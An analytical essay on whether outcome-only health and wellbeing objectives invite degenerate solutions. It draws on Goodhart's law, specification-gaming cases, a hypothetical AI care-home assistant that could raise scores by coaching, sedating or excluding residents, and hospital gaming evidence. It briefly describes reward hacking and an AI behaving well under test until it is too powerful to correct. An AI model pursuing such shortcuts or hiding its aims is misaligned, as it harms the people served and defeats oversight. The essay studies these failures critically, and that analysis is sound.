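# Do outcome-only objectives for health and wellbeing invite degenerate solutions?

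## What an outcome-only objective is and what counts as a degenerate solution

An outcome-only objective is a goal that scores the final state of the people concerned and gives no weight to how that state came about. Such goals are common in health and wellbeing. A government may aim to raise average life satisfaction across the country, a health service to provide the most years of good health its budget can buy, and a software company to have the most satisfied users. These aims look humane, and they are practical because whoever sets one can leave the method to people or machines that know more about it. But the method may include drugging people, lowering their expectations, steering their answers or leaving the unhappy ones out of the count.

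Outcome-only objectives resemble what the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick called "end-state principles", his term for theories of justice that judge who holds what at a single moment and ignore how they came to hold it. Essential Scholars (2023), in an introduction to Nozick's thought, gives an example in which Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones has no claim to the car, however fair the resulting distribution looks. An outcome-only objective for wellbeing also ignores how people reached their current state. Two people who both report 8 out of 10 count equally, even if one has made new friends and the other has taken a sedative.

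The measure is the number being scored, such as a survey answer, a survival rate or minutes of use. The optimiser is whatever searches for the highest score, and it may be a person, an institution or an AI system. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes this formally. Each possible state of the world *s* has a true value G(*s*), which the optimiser cannot observe well enough to act on, and a measured value M(*s*), which it can. The optimiser therefore picks states in which M(*s*) passes some threshold. This becomes a problem when some of those states have a high M but a low G.

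### Degenerate solutions, mistakes and surprises

A degenerate solution is a course of action that scores highly on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. The clearest examples come from machine learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories of AI systems surprising their makers. In one, a programmer rewarded an agent playing the video game Pokémon Red for every screen unlike those it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent went outdoors, found animated water and flowers whose movement kept producing new screens, and stayed there.

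Unlike an honest mistake, a degenerate solution raises the score, so anyone who watches only the score has no reason to stop it. Suppose a care home moves dinner an hour earlier in the belief that residents will sleep better, and they sleep worse. That is an honest mistake, and the score falls along with the residents' wellbeing, so the error is visible in the score. A degenerate solution also need not involve any misunderstanding by the optimiser. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a very capable AI that is given the goal of making people happy and implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. A commentary from the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains that the system might know perfectly well that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, and that goal doesn't include doing what the programmers meant.

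An unwelcome solution can still be correct if it serves the designers' purpose. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which broke a convention players learn as children, and some of them thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was what its designers wanted. Similarly, care home residents might do better in every respect once staff stop waking them at seven. The change would disrupt the rota and families would complain, but it would still serve the purpose of improving residents' wellbeing.

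Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 on a single spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. To distinguish them, someone has to know the purpose independently of the score. That is easy for the Lego task but harder for happiness, because people disagree about what the purpose is. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is all that makes a life go well, may consider an outcome a success when others think it is terrible.

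### Three kinds of target

Hedonic scores are numbers for how good people feel or how satisfied they are with their lives. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) quotes a typical survey question, "Taken overall, how satisfied are you with the life you lead?" *Happiness and Public Choice* (Frey and Stutzer, 2010) lists several other instruments, including prompts that ask people how they feel at the moment, diaries of the previous day, the share of the day a person spends in an unpleasant state, and brain scans. AI systems can also estimate such scores for situations nobody has lived through. The AI Safety Book's section *Happiness* describes a model trained on human ratings of written scenarios. It gave −4.6 to diverting a runaway train so that it hits one person and −7.9 to letting it run on towards three. An AI system could use such a function to choose its actions.

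A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a unit for comparing medical treatments. The number of QALYs is the years lived multiplied by a quality weight, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, so ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The weights come from a value set, a table based on a survey of the public that converts answers to a health questionnaire into weights. Some value sets give the worst health states negative weights. QALYs let a health service compare treatments that have little else in common. A hip operation that raises a patient's quality weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years gains 2 QALYs, and so does a drug that gives someone two extra years in full health.

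Engagement is recorded user behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. It stands in for wellbeing on the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) count engagement among the narrow proxies that most AI systems now optimise, and note that companies have a financial motive to maximise it. Engagement differs from a hospital's QALY count because the company profits from it directly, whether or not the user benefits.

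### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind this effect, all of which can arise in measuring wellbeing.

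Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in a measure. If an inspector ranks fifty care homes by a wellbeing survey, the top home is probably both good and lucky, so its true quality is probably lower than its score. This happens with any inexact measure, though the top home is still the one most likely to be best. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser pushes a measure beyond the range in which people observed it to work. In an ordinary home, few complaints may be a sign that residents are content, but in a home with no complaints at all, residents may be too drowsy or frightened to complain.

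In causal Goodhart, the optimiser raises the measure by some means other than achieving the purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant's bluntest example is a teacher who alters the grades, which teaches the pupils nothing and makes the grades useless as evidence of what they know. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the usual example, which may be legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it.

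None of this means that every target ruins its measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. They write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ, and work out what happens to the goal as the optimiser insists on an ever higher score *m*. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error does, the expected goal keeps rising:

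E[G | M > *m*] ≈ *m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* is the variance of the error and *c* is their covariance. With *a* = 3, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the expected goal rises by about three-quarters of a point for each further point on the measure. In the other case, the error can take enormous values that the goal almost never reaches, and large errors tend to occur when the goal is small. An extreme score then nearly always comes from an extreme error, and the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the score rises.

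A survey scale that stops at 10 has no such extremes, so these limits do not apply to it literally. They still point to the right question about any welfare score, which is whether the easiest way to get a very high score would improve people's wellbeing.

### Why welfare is a special case

When welfare is measured, the person whose life is at stake also provides the reading, whereas a block-stacking robot uses a separate sensor to read a block's height. Frey and Stutzer object to happiness maximisation partly for this reason, saying that it reduces citizens to "metric stations". Using people as the measuring instrument also gives an optimiser four ways to raise the score without helping anyone.

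The most direct degenerate solution is to manipulate the measurement. Frey and Gallus describe how a government that had made a national happiness index its goal could raise the index by reordering the survey questions, following up with non-respondents only where it expects happy answers, or discarding unhappy answers as insincere. Checking the answers against facts would not expose this, because the answers are subjective. Respondents can have a reason to distort the index too, such as a left-wing voter under a right-wing government who wants to report less happiness than she feels. Frey and Gallus argue from incentives and cite no happiness index that a government has rigged. Their evidence comes from related statistics, such as unemployment figures that omit the long-term unemployed.

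The optimiser can also change what people feel or expect, so that even truthful answers are misleading. The extreme version is wireheading, which means raising a pleasure or reward signal directly instead of bringing about what the signal normally tracks, as with Bostrom's electrodes. Lowered expectations are less noticeable. A man who has given up hope of walking again may report that he is satisfied with a chair by the window. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has adjusted to poor circumstances. Krakovna and colleagues give a milder case, a traffic system that gets drivers where they want to go partly by nudging them to want destinations that are easier to reach.

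Changing who is counted can also improve the measured outcome. Frey and Gallus mention leaving prisoners out of a happiness survey and including tourists. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, quote an extreme case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which an AI told to make all people happy kills everyone, because then nobody is unhappy. They show that a richer idea of wellbeing does not by itself prevent this, using a variant in which an AI told to make everyone flourish carries out a secret genocide until the few people left are all flourishing.

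Finally, an optimiser can improve its score by sacrificing things the measure leaves out. The AI Safety Book lists achievement, friendship, knowledge and autonomy as things besides pleasure that may matter to a life. If a care home is scored only on falls and infections, locking its front door improves the score, but the score doesn't count the residents' loss of their afternoon walk.

### A care home with one number to raise

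An invented example shows how these routes compare. An AI assistant runs a care home with 100 residents, and the owner scores the assistant on the residents' mean reported wellbeing, from 0 to 10. Eighty residents report 5.75 and twenty report 2.0, so the mean is (80 × 5.75 + 20 × 2.0) / 100 = 5.0. The assistant has five options.

| Course of action | Mean score | What produces the change |
|---|---|---|
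| Better care | 5.5 | Every resident's life improves by 0.5 |
| Moving out the twenty lowest | 5.75 | The unhappiest residents leave the count |
| Teaching residents to expect less | 7.0 | The same life now seems good enough |
| Coaching their answers | 8.0 | The reading changes and nothing else does |
| Sedation | 8.5 | Residents feel calm and lose much of their waking life |

Better care ranks last. It would have to add 0.75 for every resident to match moving out the twenty, and 3.5 to match sedation. This ranking can hold even if the assistant predicts all five scores exactly and has a good grasp of what the owner had in mind. The courses can also be combined. A home that moves out the twenty and then improves care for the other eighty reaches 6.25, so the same plan can include both real care and a degenerate solution, and the owner cannot tell from the rising score which of them caused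 the increase.

Because the numbers are invented, the case is no evidence of how often cheating outscores care in practice. If coaching had shifted the answers by only a tenth of a point, care would have scored higher. The ranking depends entirely on how easily each approach raises the score, since nothing in the objective favours care. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit their scoring, reports the same weakness in software agents. A check on the final state leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained, and the agents find "degenerate shortcuts".

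Almost everyone would reject the four bad courses, but people disagree about what is wrong with the objective that rewards them. Some blame its form, because a goal that scores only results will reward bad means whenever they work. Others blame the measure, and argue that a score which counted everyone and captured all that matters in their lives would rank better care highest. Others would make people's own preferences the target, so sedation would score badly because the residents do not want it. Another remedy is to score or restrict the steps taken, which would rule out coached answers however high the result. On the capability view, the target should be what people are really able to do and be, which a sedated resident has lost whatever number she reports.

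## The view that scoring results alone is the fault

Some critics blame the form of outcome-only objectives, which score results regardless of method. In the care home, a point gained by coaching answers counts as much as a point gained by kindness. Any preference for the decent method therefore has to come from somewhere else, such as the law, the conscience of the staff, or the decent method happening to be the cheapest.

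Scoring results alone would do no harm if the only way to get a high score were to improve someone's life, but few scores work like that. A smile, a survey answer or a heartbeat on a given date can have many causes besides a good life. Improving a life also tends to take more resources than other ways of raising the score. Treating a resident's depression, for example, takes more staff and time than sedating her, and is less certain to work.

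An optimiser that searches more widely is likely to find a bad route sooner. Suppose one in a thousand possible plans for the care home would outscore honest care while doing the residents no good. A manager who considers ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. A system that considers 1,000 has a 63% chance, and one that considers 5,000 has a 99% chance. (The chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the share of such plans and *n* is the number considered.) Real searches are not random, but one that moves towards higher scores should find these plans sooner than a random search would. A weak optimiser may therefore behave well for years only because it has not searched widely, and the owner could infer little from its record about how a stronger one would behave.

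An outcome-only score, by definition, treats all routes to the same result alike. The claim that there is nearly always an easy route that gets the result without benefiting the person is empirical and needs evidence.

### Bostrom's smiling people

Bostrom uses his best-known examples to answer people who think careful wording would solve the problem. Suppose programmers give a very capable AI the goal of making people smile, expecting it to tell jokes. The AI instead paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin, which is quicker and more reliable. If the programmers add a rule against interfering directly with facial muscles, the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, the AI implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres.

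Bostrom calls this kind of degenerate solution perverse instantiation. According to the IEET commentary, he expects patches to fail because people have habits of thought that rule out strange options before they consciously consider them, and an AI may lack those habits. Each new rule therefore blocks a method that somebody thought of and leaves the others open. Testing may not help either, because an AI that understood what its programmers intended could behave as they hoped until it was too powerful for them to correct.

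These thought experiments can show that a goal permits a terrible solution, but not how likely any real system is to choose it. The commentary mentions Richard Loosemore's objection that the examples assume one particular style of AI that developers need not build. It also admits uncertainty about how seriously to take such remote possibilities. In the smile example, a critic could blame the choice of measure, since a smile is a poor measure of anything that matters. Happiness is a more serious target, but Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment about a life of simulated pleasure, raises the question of whether permanent, electrically induced bliss would be a failure at all.

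### A government with a happiness target

The economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reach a similar conclusion without imagining any new technology. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, object that the proposal to maximise happiness assumes a benevolent government. In their model, politicians choose policies to maximise

G = G(H, P, I)

where H is what they believe makes the population happy, P is the private benefit they get from holding office, and I is their party's ideological goals. They also need enough votes to be re-elected. When their seats are safe, P and I can pull policy away from happiness. When their seats are at risk, they chase votes, and votes depend partly on what people hold the government responsible for, which may have little to do with what makes them happy.

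Once a happiness index becomes politically important, politicians have a reason to use the tricks that Frey and Gallus describe. Frey and Stutzer's main precedent is the euro, which countries could join only if they kept their budget deficits below 3% of national income and their public debt below 60%. Many governments, most notably those of Greece and Italy, met the limits on paper with accounting tricks that were legal but defeated the purpose of the limits. A government that cannot tamper with an index can instead promote a more flattering one from the many that happiness research offers.

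The precedent is good but imperfect, because finance ministries compile their own deficit figures, whereas an independent statistics office could run a happiness survey and publish its methods in advance. The argument also applies to measures of process, which its users may not want. A politician who would manipulate a happiness index would also manipulate a count of public consultations held. So the argument is a reason against attaching political rewards to any number, and only partly a reason against scoring outcomes.

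Frey and Stutzer make roughly that distinction. They want governments to publish happiness indicators, preferably several and broken down by region, to inform public debate. They oppose making one of them the objective to maximise, and would put the effort into improving political institutions instead.

### Keeping a patient alive for a year

Hospitals have worked under outcome targets for decades, so the evidence from them is much better. In 2018, surgeons at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey transplanted 38 hearts. Six of the patients died within a year, which gave the programme a one-year survival rate of 84.2%, compared with about 91.5% nationally at the time. In October 2019 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published recordings of meetings in which the transplant team discussed how to avoid a seventh death.

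The patient they were discussing was Darryl Young, a 61-year-old Navy veteran and former truck driver. He received his new heart on 21 September 2018, suffered brain damage and never woke up. If he had died within the year, the survival rate would have dropped to 81.6%. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 or over, compared each programme's one-year survival with the rate its model predicted. CMS could audit a programme that fell too far short and stop paying for its transplants if it found serious problems. More than 20 transplant programmes had lost Medicare funding over the previous decade, and most had closed.

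In April 2019 the programme's director, Mark Zucker, told the team that they needed to keep Young alive until at least 30 June, the date of the next official survival report. He advised them to wait until September to offer the family palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of longer life. In May he called the plan "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical", and argued that doctors save nobody if their programme shuts down.

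Young's sister Andrea had the authority to make medical decisions for him. According to ProPublica, nobody at the hospital asked what she wanted for him until late July, ten months after the operation. The conversation lasted about ten minutes, and she was already late to collect her sons from school. On 21 September 2019 Young was still alive and in the hospital, so he counted as a survivor. ProPublica's coverage of the family's lawsuit reported that he died on 12 September 2022 without ever waking.

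The one-year mark also affected patients who were doing far better. Yosry Awad, another heart recipient, hoped to go home for a holiday weekend in May 2019. Three people familiar with his case said he no longer had a medical need to stay. According to a note in his record, he would remain until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary". On one of the recordings, a surgeon recalled an earlier lung patient who stayed until day 366, moved to a rehabilitation centre and died there the same day.

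CMS inspected the hospital after the story appeared and in December 2019 found that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", CMS's most serious category of violation. ProPublica's account of the inspectors' reports describes ten adverse events between January 2018 and April 2019. Three heart patients had suffered brain damage within seven months, apparently from similar causes. After each of the first two cases, the hospital's review recommended checking the blood-pressure monitoring equipment, but the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had. The third patient's surgery date matched Young's. His doctors had written "overall prognosis is poor" in his notes in June, but the inspectors found no evidence that they had told his next of kin. They also found that the hospital had failed to obtain informed consent or ask about patients' advance wishes.

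The hospital disputed much of this, saying that the inspectors lacked the expertise to diagnose the causes of bad outcomes, that its records showed regular communication with Young's family, and that the recordings were selective. CMS lifted the "immediate jeopardy" label within days, after the hospital changed some of its policies. When Zucker left after a year on leave, ProPublica reported that outside lawyers hired by the hospital had concluded that concern about survival rates had not affected Young's care, and that the care was not unethical. This is hard to reconcile with the recordings, in which the director gave the programme's survival as the reason for the plan.

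The case fits the argument closely. The hospital could raise its survival rate by fixing the monitoring that its own reviews had criticised, or by keeping an unconscious man's heart beating until a particular date. Only better monitoring would have helped patients, but both would have counted equally towards the rate. Zucker understood the purpose of the measure and explained to his colleagues why he was working around it.

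### Surgeons with published death rates

One hospital's behaviour in one bad year is weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Studies of whole systems are more useful, and the best known of them is about avoiding operations on people who might die, a less conspicuous way to protect a survival rate.

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on the death rates of patients who had heart bypass surgery. Supporters hoped that patients would use them to find the best surgeons and that hospitals would improve to attract patients. Sceptics feared that surgeons would turn away the sickest. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested both ideas with national Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, comparing the two states with the rest of the country before and after the report cards began. It looked at all patients whose condition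 might have led to heart surgery, whether or not they had it. This is the study's strength, because a patient whom a surgeon turns away is missing from the surgeon's published death rate but still appears in the Medicare records.

Dranove and colleagues found evidence for both predictions. After the report cards were published, patients were better matched to hospitals, but doctors and hospitals also began selecting their patients. Severely ill patients got fewer bypass operations and more of the less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, spending rose and health worsened, particularly among sicker patients. A later systematic review, *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, reports only marginal statistical evidence that average mortality across all patients rose, by about 0.45 percentage points. Dranove and colleagues limited their overall conclusion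 to the short run.

Later research has mostly confirmed that surgeons become more cautious. A 2026 review, *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, calls this the most consistently documented side effect of publishing results. It describes a survey of New York heart surgeons about two patients who were equally likely to die. One needed a bypass, which would appear in the published figures, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, which would not. Of the surgeons, 66% said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. Publication is the obvious explanation because the risk was the same, although surgeons may not do what they say in a survey.

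Studies of actual treatment are harder to interpret. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes* examined patients in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. In states that published results, these patients were less likely to receive a mechanical pump and more likely to die in hospital. Those whose shock followed a heart attack also received fewer pumps in these states, but their death rate did not differ significantly. States differ in many ways besides their reporting rules, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of publication.

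### Penalties for patients who come back

In 2010, Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, the largest test of outcome scoring in American hospitals. Nearly a fifth of Medicare patients were returning to hospital soon after discharge, and many of those returns were avoidable. From October 2012, Medicare cut payments to hospitals where an unusually high share of patients came back within 30 days after treatment for a heart attack, heart failure or pneumonia. The penalty can reach 3% of a hospital's Medicare payments. In 2014–2015, about two-thirds of American hospitals paid a total of $428 million.

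The programme does not prescribe how hospitals should reduce readmissions. A hospital can plan discharges better and arrange early follow-up visits, or it can decline to admit people who return. It can also keep them "under observation", which counts as outpatient care even if they spend the night in a hospital bed. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* notes that the official measure counts only inpatient readmissions. A patient who dies at home does not count as a readmission either.

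Readmissions fell, but a 2017 study of more than 115,000 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals found that deaths rose after the penalties began. Deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%, and deaths within a year from 31.3% to 36.3%, according to HealthExec's *Readmissions penalties don't increase mortality rates*. Gregg Fonarow, one of the researchers, said this could mean 5,000 to 10,000 extra deaths a year nationwide (BenefitsPRO, 2017). The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, then ran its own analysis and found no increase in deaths caused by the programme.

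Two much larger studies in 2018 also disagreed. *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) divided 8.3 million hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 into four periods, two before the programme was announced and two after. Among heart failure patients, the death rate in the 30 days after discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, then by 0.49 points after the announcement and another 0.52 after the penalties started. The rate for pneumonia patients, which had been nearly flat, rose by 0.26 and then 0.44 points. The rate for heart attack patients did not rise. Most of the increase came from patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning sick people away.

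Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, used largely the same Medicare records but looked for a change in the monthly trend when the programme began. The change in readmissions is clear. Among heart failure patients, they had been flat before the announcement and fell by 0.085 percentage points a month afterwards. Deaths after discharge were rising by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 afterwards, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the rise really sped up. The study also found that heart failure deaths had started climbing around 2007, three years before the programme existed.

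Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting deaths. If hospitals send dying patients home earlier, fewer deaths happen in hospital and more happen in the weeks after discharge, even if nobody dies sooner. Khera and colleagues found that the share of heart failure patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while the share who died in the month after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%. Wadhera and colleagues also counted deaths within 45 days of admission, which avoids this problem, and found no significant increase for any of the three conditions. They concluded that nobody yet knew whether the policy was to blame.

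Studies like these compare the whole country before and after a date, so anything else that changed around 2010 can distort the results. Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, reduced that problem by comparing hospitals where the penalty was a stronger incentive with those where it was weaker. He attributed two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties. About half of the fall came from better care, and the rest from hospitals becoming choosier about which returning patients to admit. Heart attack deaths also fell. An earlier working paper version found that hospitals became less willing to admit returning patients only when those patients could trigger a penalty. It also reports suggestive evidence that the patients they turned away were harmed.

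The programme probably did some good for heart attack patients. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* supports this, finding that the death rate among Black heart attack patients fell 1.5 percentage points below its earlier trend, while the rate among white patients stayed close to its trend. The programme's effect on heart failure patients is still disputed. A 2022 review, *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States*, includes a further study of about 124,000 heart failure patients whose death rate rose in the penalty years. The evidence that some hospitals gamed the measure is stronger than the evidence that the gaming caused deaths.

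### Whether better scoring would have prevented this

Defenders of outcome scoring can accept all of this and still blame the details of how Newark was scored. Its survival rate covered only 38 patients, depended on a single date and carried a severe penalty. Each death moves such a rate by 2.6 percentage points. If every patient had exactly the national chance of surviving, six or more would still die in about one year out of ten, and seven or more in about one year out of 25. A programme could therefore incur the penalty partly through bad luck, which would strongly tempt it to cheat. But the rate was also useful, because it fell well below average in a year when, as inspectors later found, patients were suffering injuries that the hospital had failed to learn from. Without outcome data, inspectors might have had no reason to look.

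Longer follow-up would have removed the special importance of day 365 and made the trick more expensive. ProPublica cites a cost of more than $3,000 a day for intensive care, or about $1.1 million a year. Zucker put the cost of a federal improvement agreement at $2 million, so one year of intensive care could seem cheaper than an agreement, but five years would not. However, Young lived for nearly four years after his operation, so a three-year survival rate would also have counted him as a success. Later dates make this kind of gaming harder, but they still count being alive as success. A quality weight like those used in QALYs would address that problem more directly, because a year in a vegetative state would add little or nothing to the score.

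Risk adjustment is the standard remedy when surgeons avoid sick patients. It divides the number of deaths by the number a statistical model would expect for patients that ill, instead of comparing raw death rates. In an invented example, a surgeon has 100 candidates for an operation. Eighty are fairly healthy, and 1% of them will die if she operates. The other twenty are very ill, and 10% of them will die if she operates but 20% if she doesn't.

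| | Operates on all 100 | Refuses the twenty sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw death rate after surgery | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Actual ÷ expected deaths, accurate model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Actual ÷ expected deaths, model that puts the sickest at 6% | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Expected deaths among all 100 (operated on or refused) | 2.8 | 4.8 |

On the raw rate, refusing the twenty makes her look nearly three times as good, though two more people die. With an accurate model, she gains nothing by refusing them. But if the model underestimates how ill they are, treating them hurts her score again, and models tend to be weakest for unusual and urgent cases. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* describes a British analysis that found EuroSCORE II, a widely used risk model for heart surgery, poorly calibrated for emergency operations. New York adjusted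 its published death rates for risk from the start, and surgeons there still told researchers that they would hesitate over the sickest bypass patients. Adjustment reduces the reward for avoiding these patients, but surgeons also have to trust it, and they often notice things about a patient that the model doesn't include.

Changing what a measure counts can close a loophole completely. Under the readmissions programme, a patient who dies soon after discharge without returning does not add to the hospital's readmission rate. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* examines a measure that counts either a death or a readmission as a failure. A hospital could then no longer benefit from a death at home, but it could still avoid recording a readmission by keeping a returning patient under observation, unless the measure counted those stays too.

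Another option is to keep the score and reduce the pressure, but the pressure also produces the benefits. *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (Healthcare Economist, 2012), a review of this research, concludes that report cards change how surgeons select patients, and improve the quality of care, only when the public can see them. CMS reduced the pressure on transplant programmes in November 2019, when a new rule let them keep their Medicare funding without submitting outcome data, although a federally funded registry went on publishing survival rates. Newark's one-year survival was still below the national average for operations between 2021 and mid-2023. One hospital's results cannot show whether the rule helped or hurt, but they illustrate that removing an incentive to cheat does not by itself improve care.

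The overall record also counts against rejecting outcome scores altogether. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) summarises reviews which found that publishing results has mostly positive effects and may reduce deaths, although the underlying studies vary widely. In theory, as Gupta and colleagues point out in a later study of the readmissions programme, paying for results can work better than paying for prescribed steps if hospitals find more effective methods than a regulator would have required. Freedom to choose their methods let some hospitals turn patients away, but it also let others improve their care. Process rules have also worked in some cases, and hospitals have evaded them in others.

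The hospital evidence supports a narrower claim than the one critics of outcome scoring begin with. Outcome scores leave bad routes open, and respectable institutions staffed by trained professionals take them, but they also make honest improvements. In the readmissions programme, the two contributed about equally. Hospitals are also fairly weak optimisers, because their staff have professional ethics, face lawsuits and talk to journalists. Current and former employees helped to expose what happened in Newark. An optimiser without those restraints might rely much more heavily on the bad routes, as Bostrom expects, but hospital data cannot show how much more.

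After hearing the recordings in the Newark case, Andrea Young said that at the very least the doctors "could be honest". Even if CMS had measured survival over five years, adjusted it perfectly for risk and weighted it for quality of life, the programme would have received the same score for her brother whether or not anyone had told her the truth. CMS could have added a point for informing the family, but that would reward a step in his care, so the objective would no longer score results alone. Anyone who wants to keep outcome-only scoring has to say either that telling her mattered only because of what it would have changed, or that a better account of outcomes would include having been told the truth.

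## The view that the measure is at fault, not the form

Outcome-only scoring can account for Andrea Young's complaint. If it was bad that the doctors did not tell her the truth, then a world in which they told her is better, and a good measure would give it a higher score. The same reasoning applies to every degenerate solution. Anyone who calls a result degenerate must think that something about it is bad. If that bad thing is part of the result, the measure left it out, and its designers can add it. If nothing about the result is bad, it is hard to see what the complaint is.

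In the care home, coaching changes the residents' answers but not their lives, so an accurate measure of their lives would leave the mean at 5.0. The twenty unhappiest residents are still unhappy after they move out, and the measure could keep counting them. Sedated residents have lost most of their waking hours and the company of their friends, which a single question about satisfaction doesn't capture. If the measure closed these gaps, better care would score higher than coaching, moving residents out or sedation, without any rule about methods. The assistant would also stay free to find kinds of care that its owner has never thought of.

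### Turning a rule about means into a feature of the outcome

Some complaints seem to be about the method itself. Many people think it wrong to lie to a resident even if she never finds out and is no worse off. Philosophers have a technique for such cases called consequentialising. It turns a theory that judges acts directly into one that ranks outcomes but reaches the same verdicts. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's 1993 recipe for doing this. If a theory forbids breaking promises, the rewritten version holds "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that the recipe works for any plausible moral theory.

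This view relies on a broad reading of "outcome". Classical utilitarians use the word for what an act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to include everything that would be the case if someone performed the act. Brown takes the outcome to be an entire possible world. On this reading, "she feels calm" and "she feels calm because a nurse drugged her in secret" describe different outcomes, and one can score lower than the other.

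Whether a score is "outcome-only" depends partly on what counts as an outcome. A score that covers the whole history takes into account how the final state came about, so it is not strictly outcome-only, although many consequentialists would still call it a score of outcomes. A consequentialist and a critic of outcome scoring could therefore agree on everything the care-home assistant should do and disagree only about what to call its objective.

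They would still have to decide whose conduct counts. Suppose the assistant can stop two carers from each deceiving a resident only by deceiving one resident itself. An objective that subtracts a point for every deception favours the lie, since it leaves one deception instead of two, but a rule against deceiving people forbids it. Consequentialisers usually respond by giving each agent its own ranking, in which its own wrongs weigh more heavily than other people's. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying, in these terms, as roughly an instruction to each agent to treat her own lies as infinitely bad.

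Brown replies that once everybody has a different ranking, there is no longer a single good for everyone to maximise. He also finds theories that resist the recipe for other reasons, including any rule under which people should settle for a result that is good enough. For example, a rule might permit every option with at least 80% of the best available wellbeing. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, it permits the 100 but forbids the 80. If they are worth 100, 80 and 60, it permits both the 100 and the 80. Maximising a single ranking of outcomes cannot produce both results, so settling for "good enough" is not a form of maximising.

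### Whether the rewriting does any work

The standard objection is that the rewritten theory gives the right answers only because someone already knew them. The owner must decide that secret drugging is wrong before deciding that it should lower the score, so the ranking just restates that judgment. The philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross made a similar point in the early twentieth century, arguing that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad because breaking promises is wrong. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) adds that rewriting the theory this way gives up what made consequentialism attractive, a view of action on which killing someone and letting someone die amount to the same thing. A ranking that treats killing as worse is inconsistent with that view.

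Dreier accepts that the two versions mean the same thing and concludes that the distinction between them is unimportant, like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. That may be right about moral theories, but the choice has practical effects for someone designing an objective. When a rule forbidding coaching is turned into a penalty within a score, the size of the penalty matters. Coaching raised the home's mean to 8.0 and better care raised it to 5.5, so any penalty smaller than 2.5 points leaves coaching ahead. An infinite penalty prevents this, but then the slightest chance of a coached answer outweighs everything else the home could do for its residents. A finite penalty is sometimes useful because it avoids that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Seth Lazar, who consequentialises his own theory so that he can apply it when people are unsure what their acts will bring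 about.

Under either version, the owner also needs to know what the staff said to residents before the survey, so consequentialising does not remove the need to monitor the steps.

### What happens to whatever the objective leaves out

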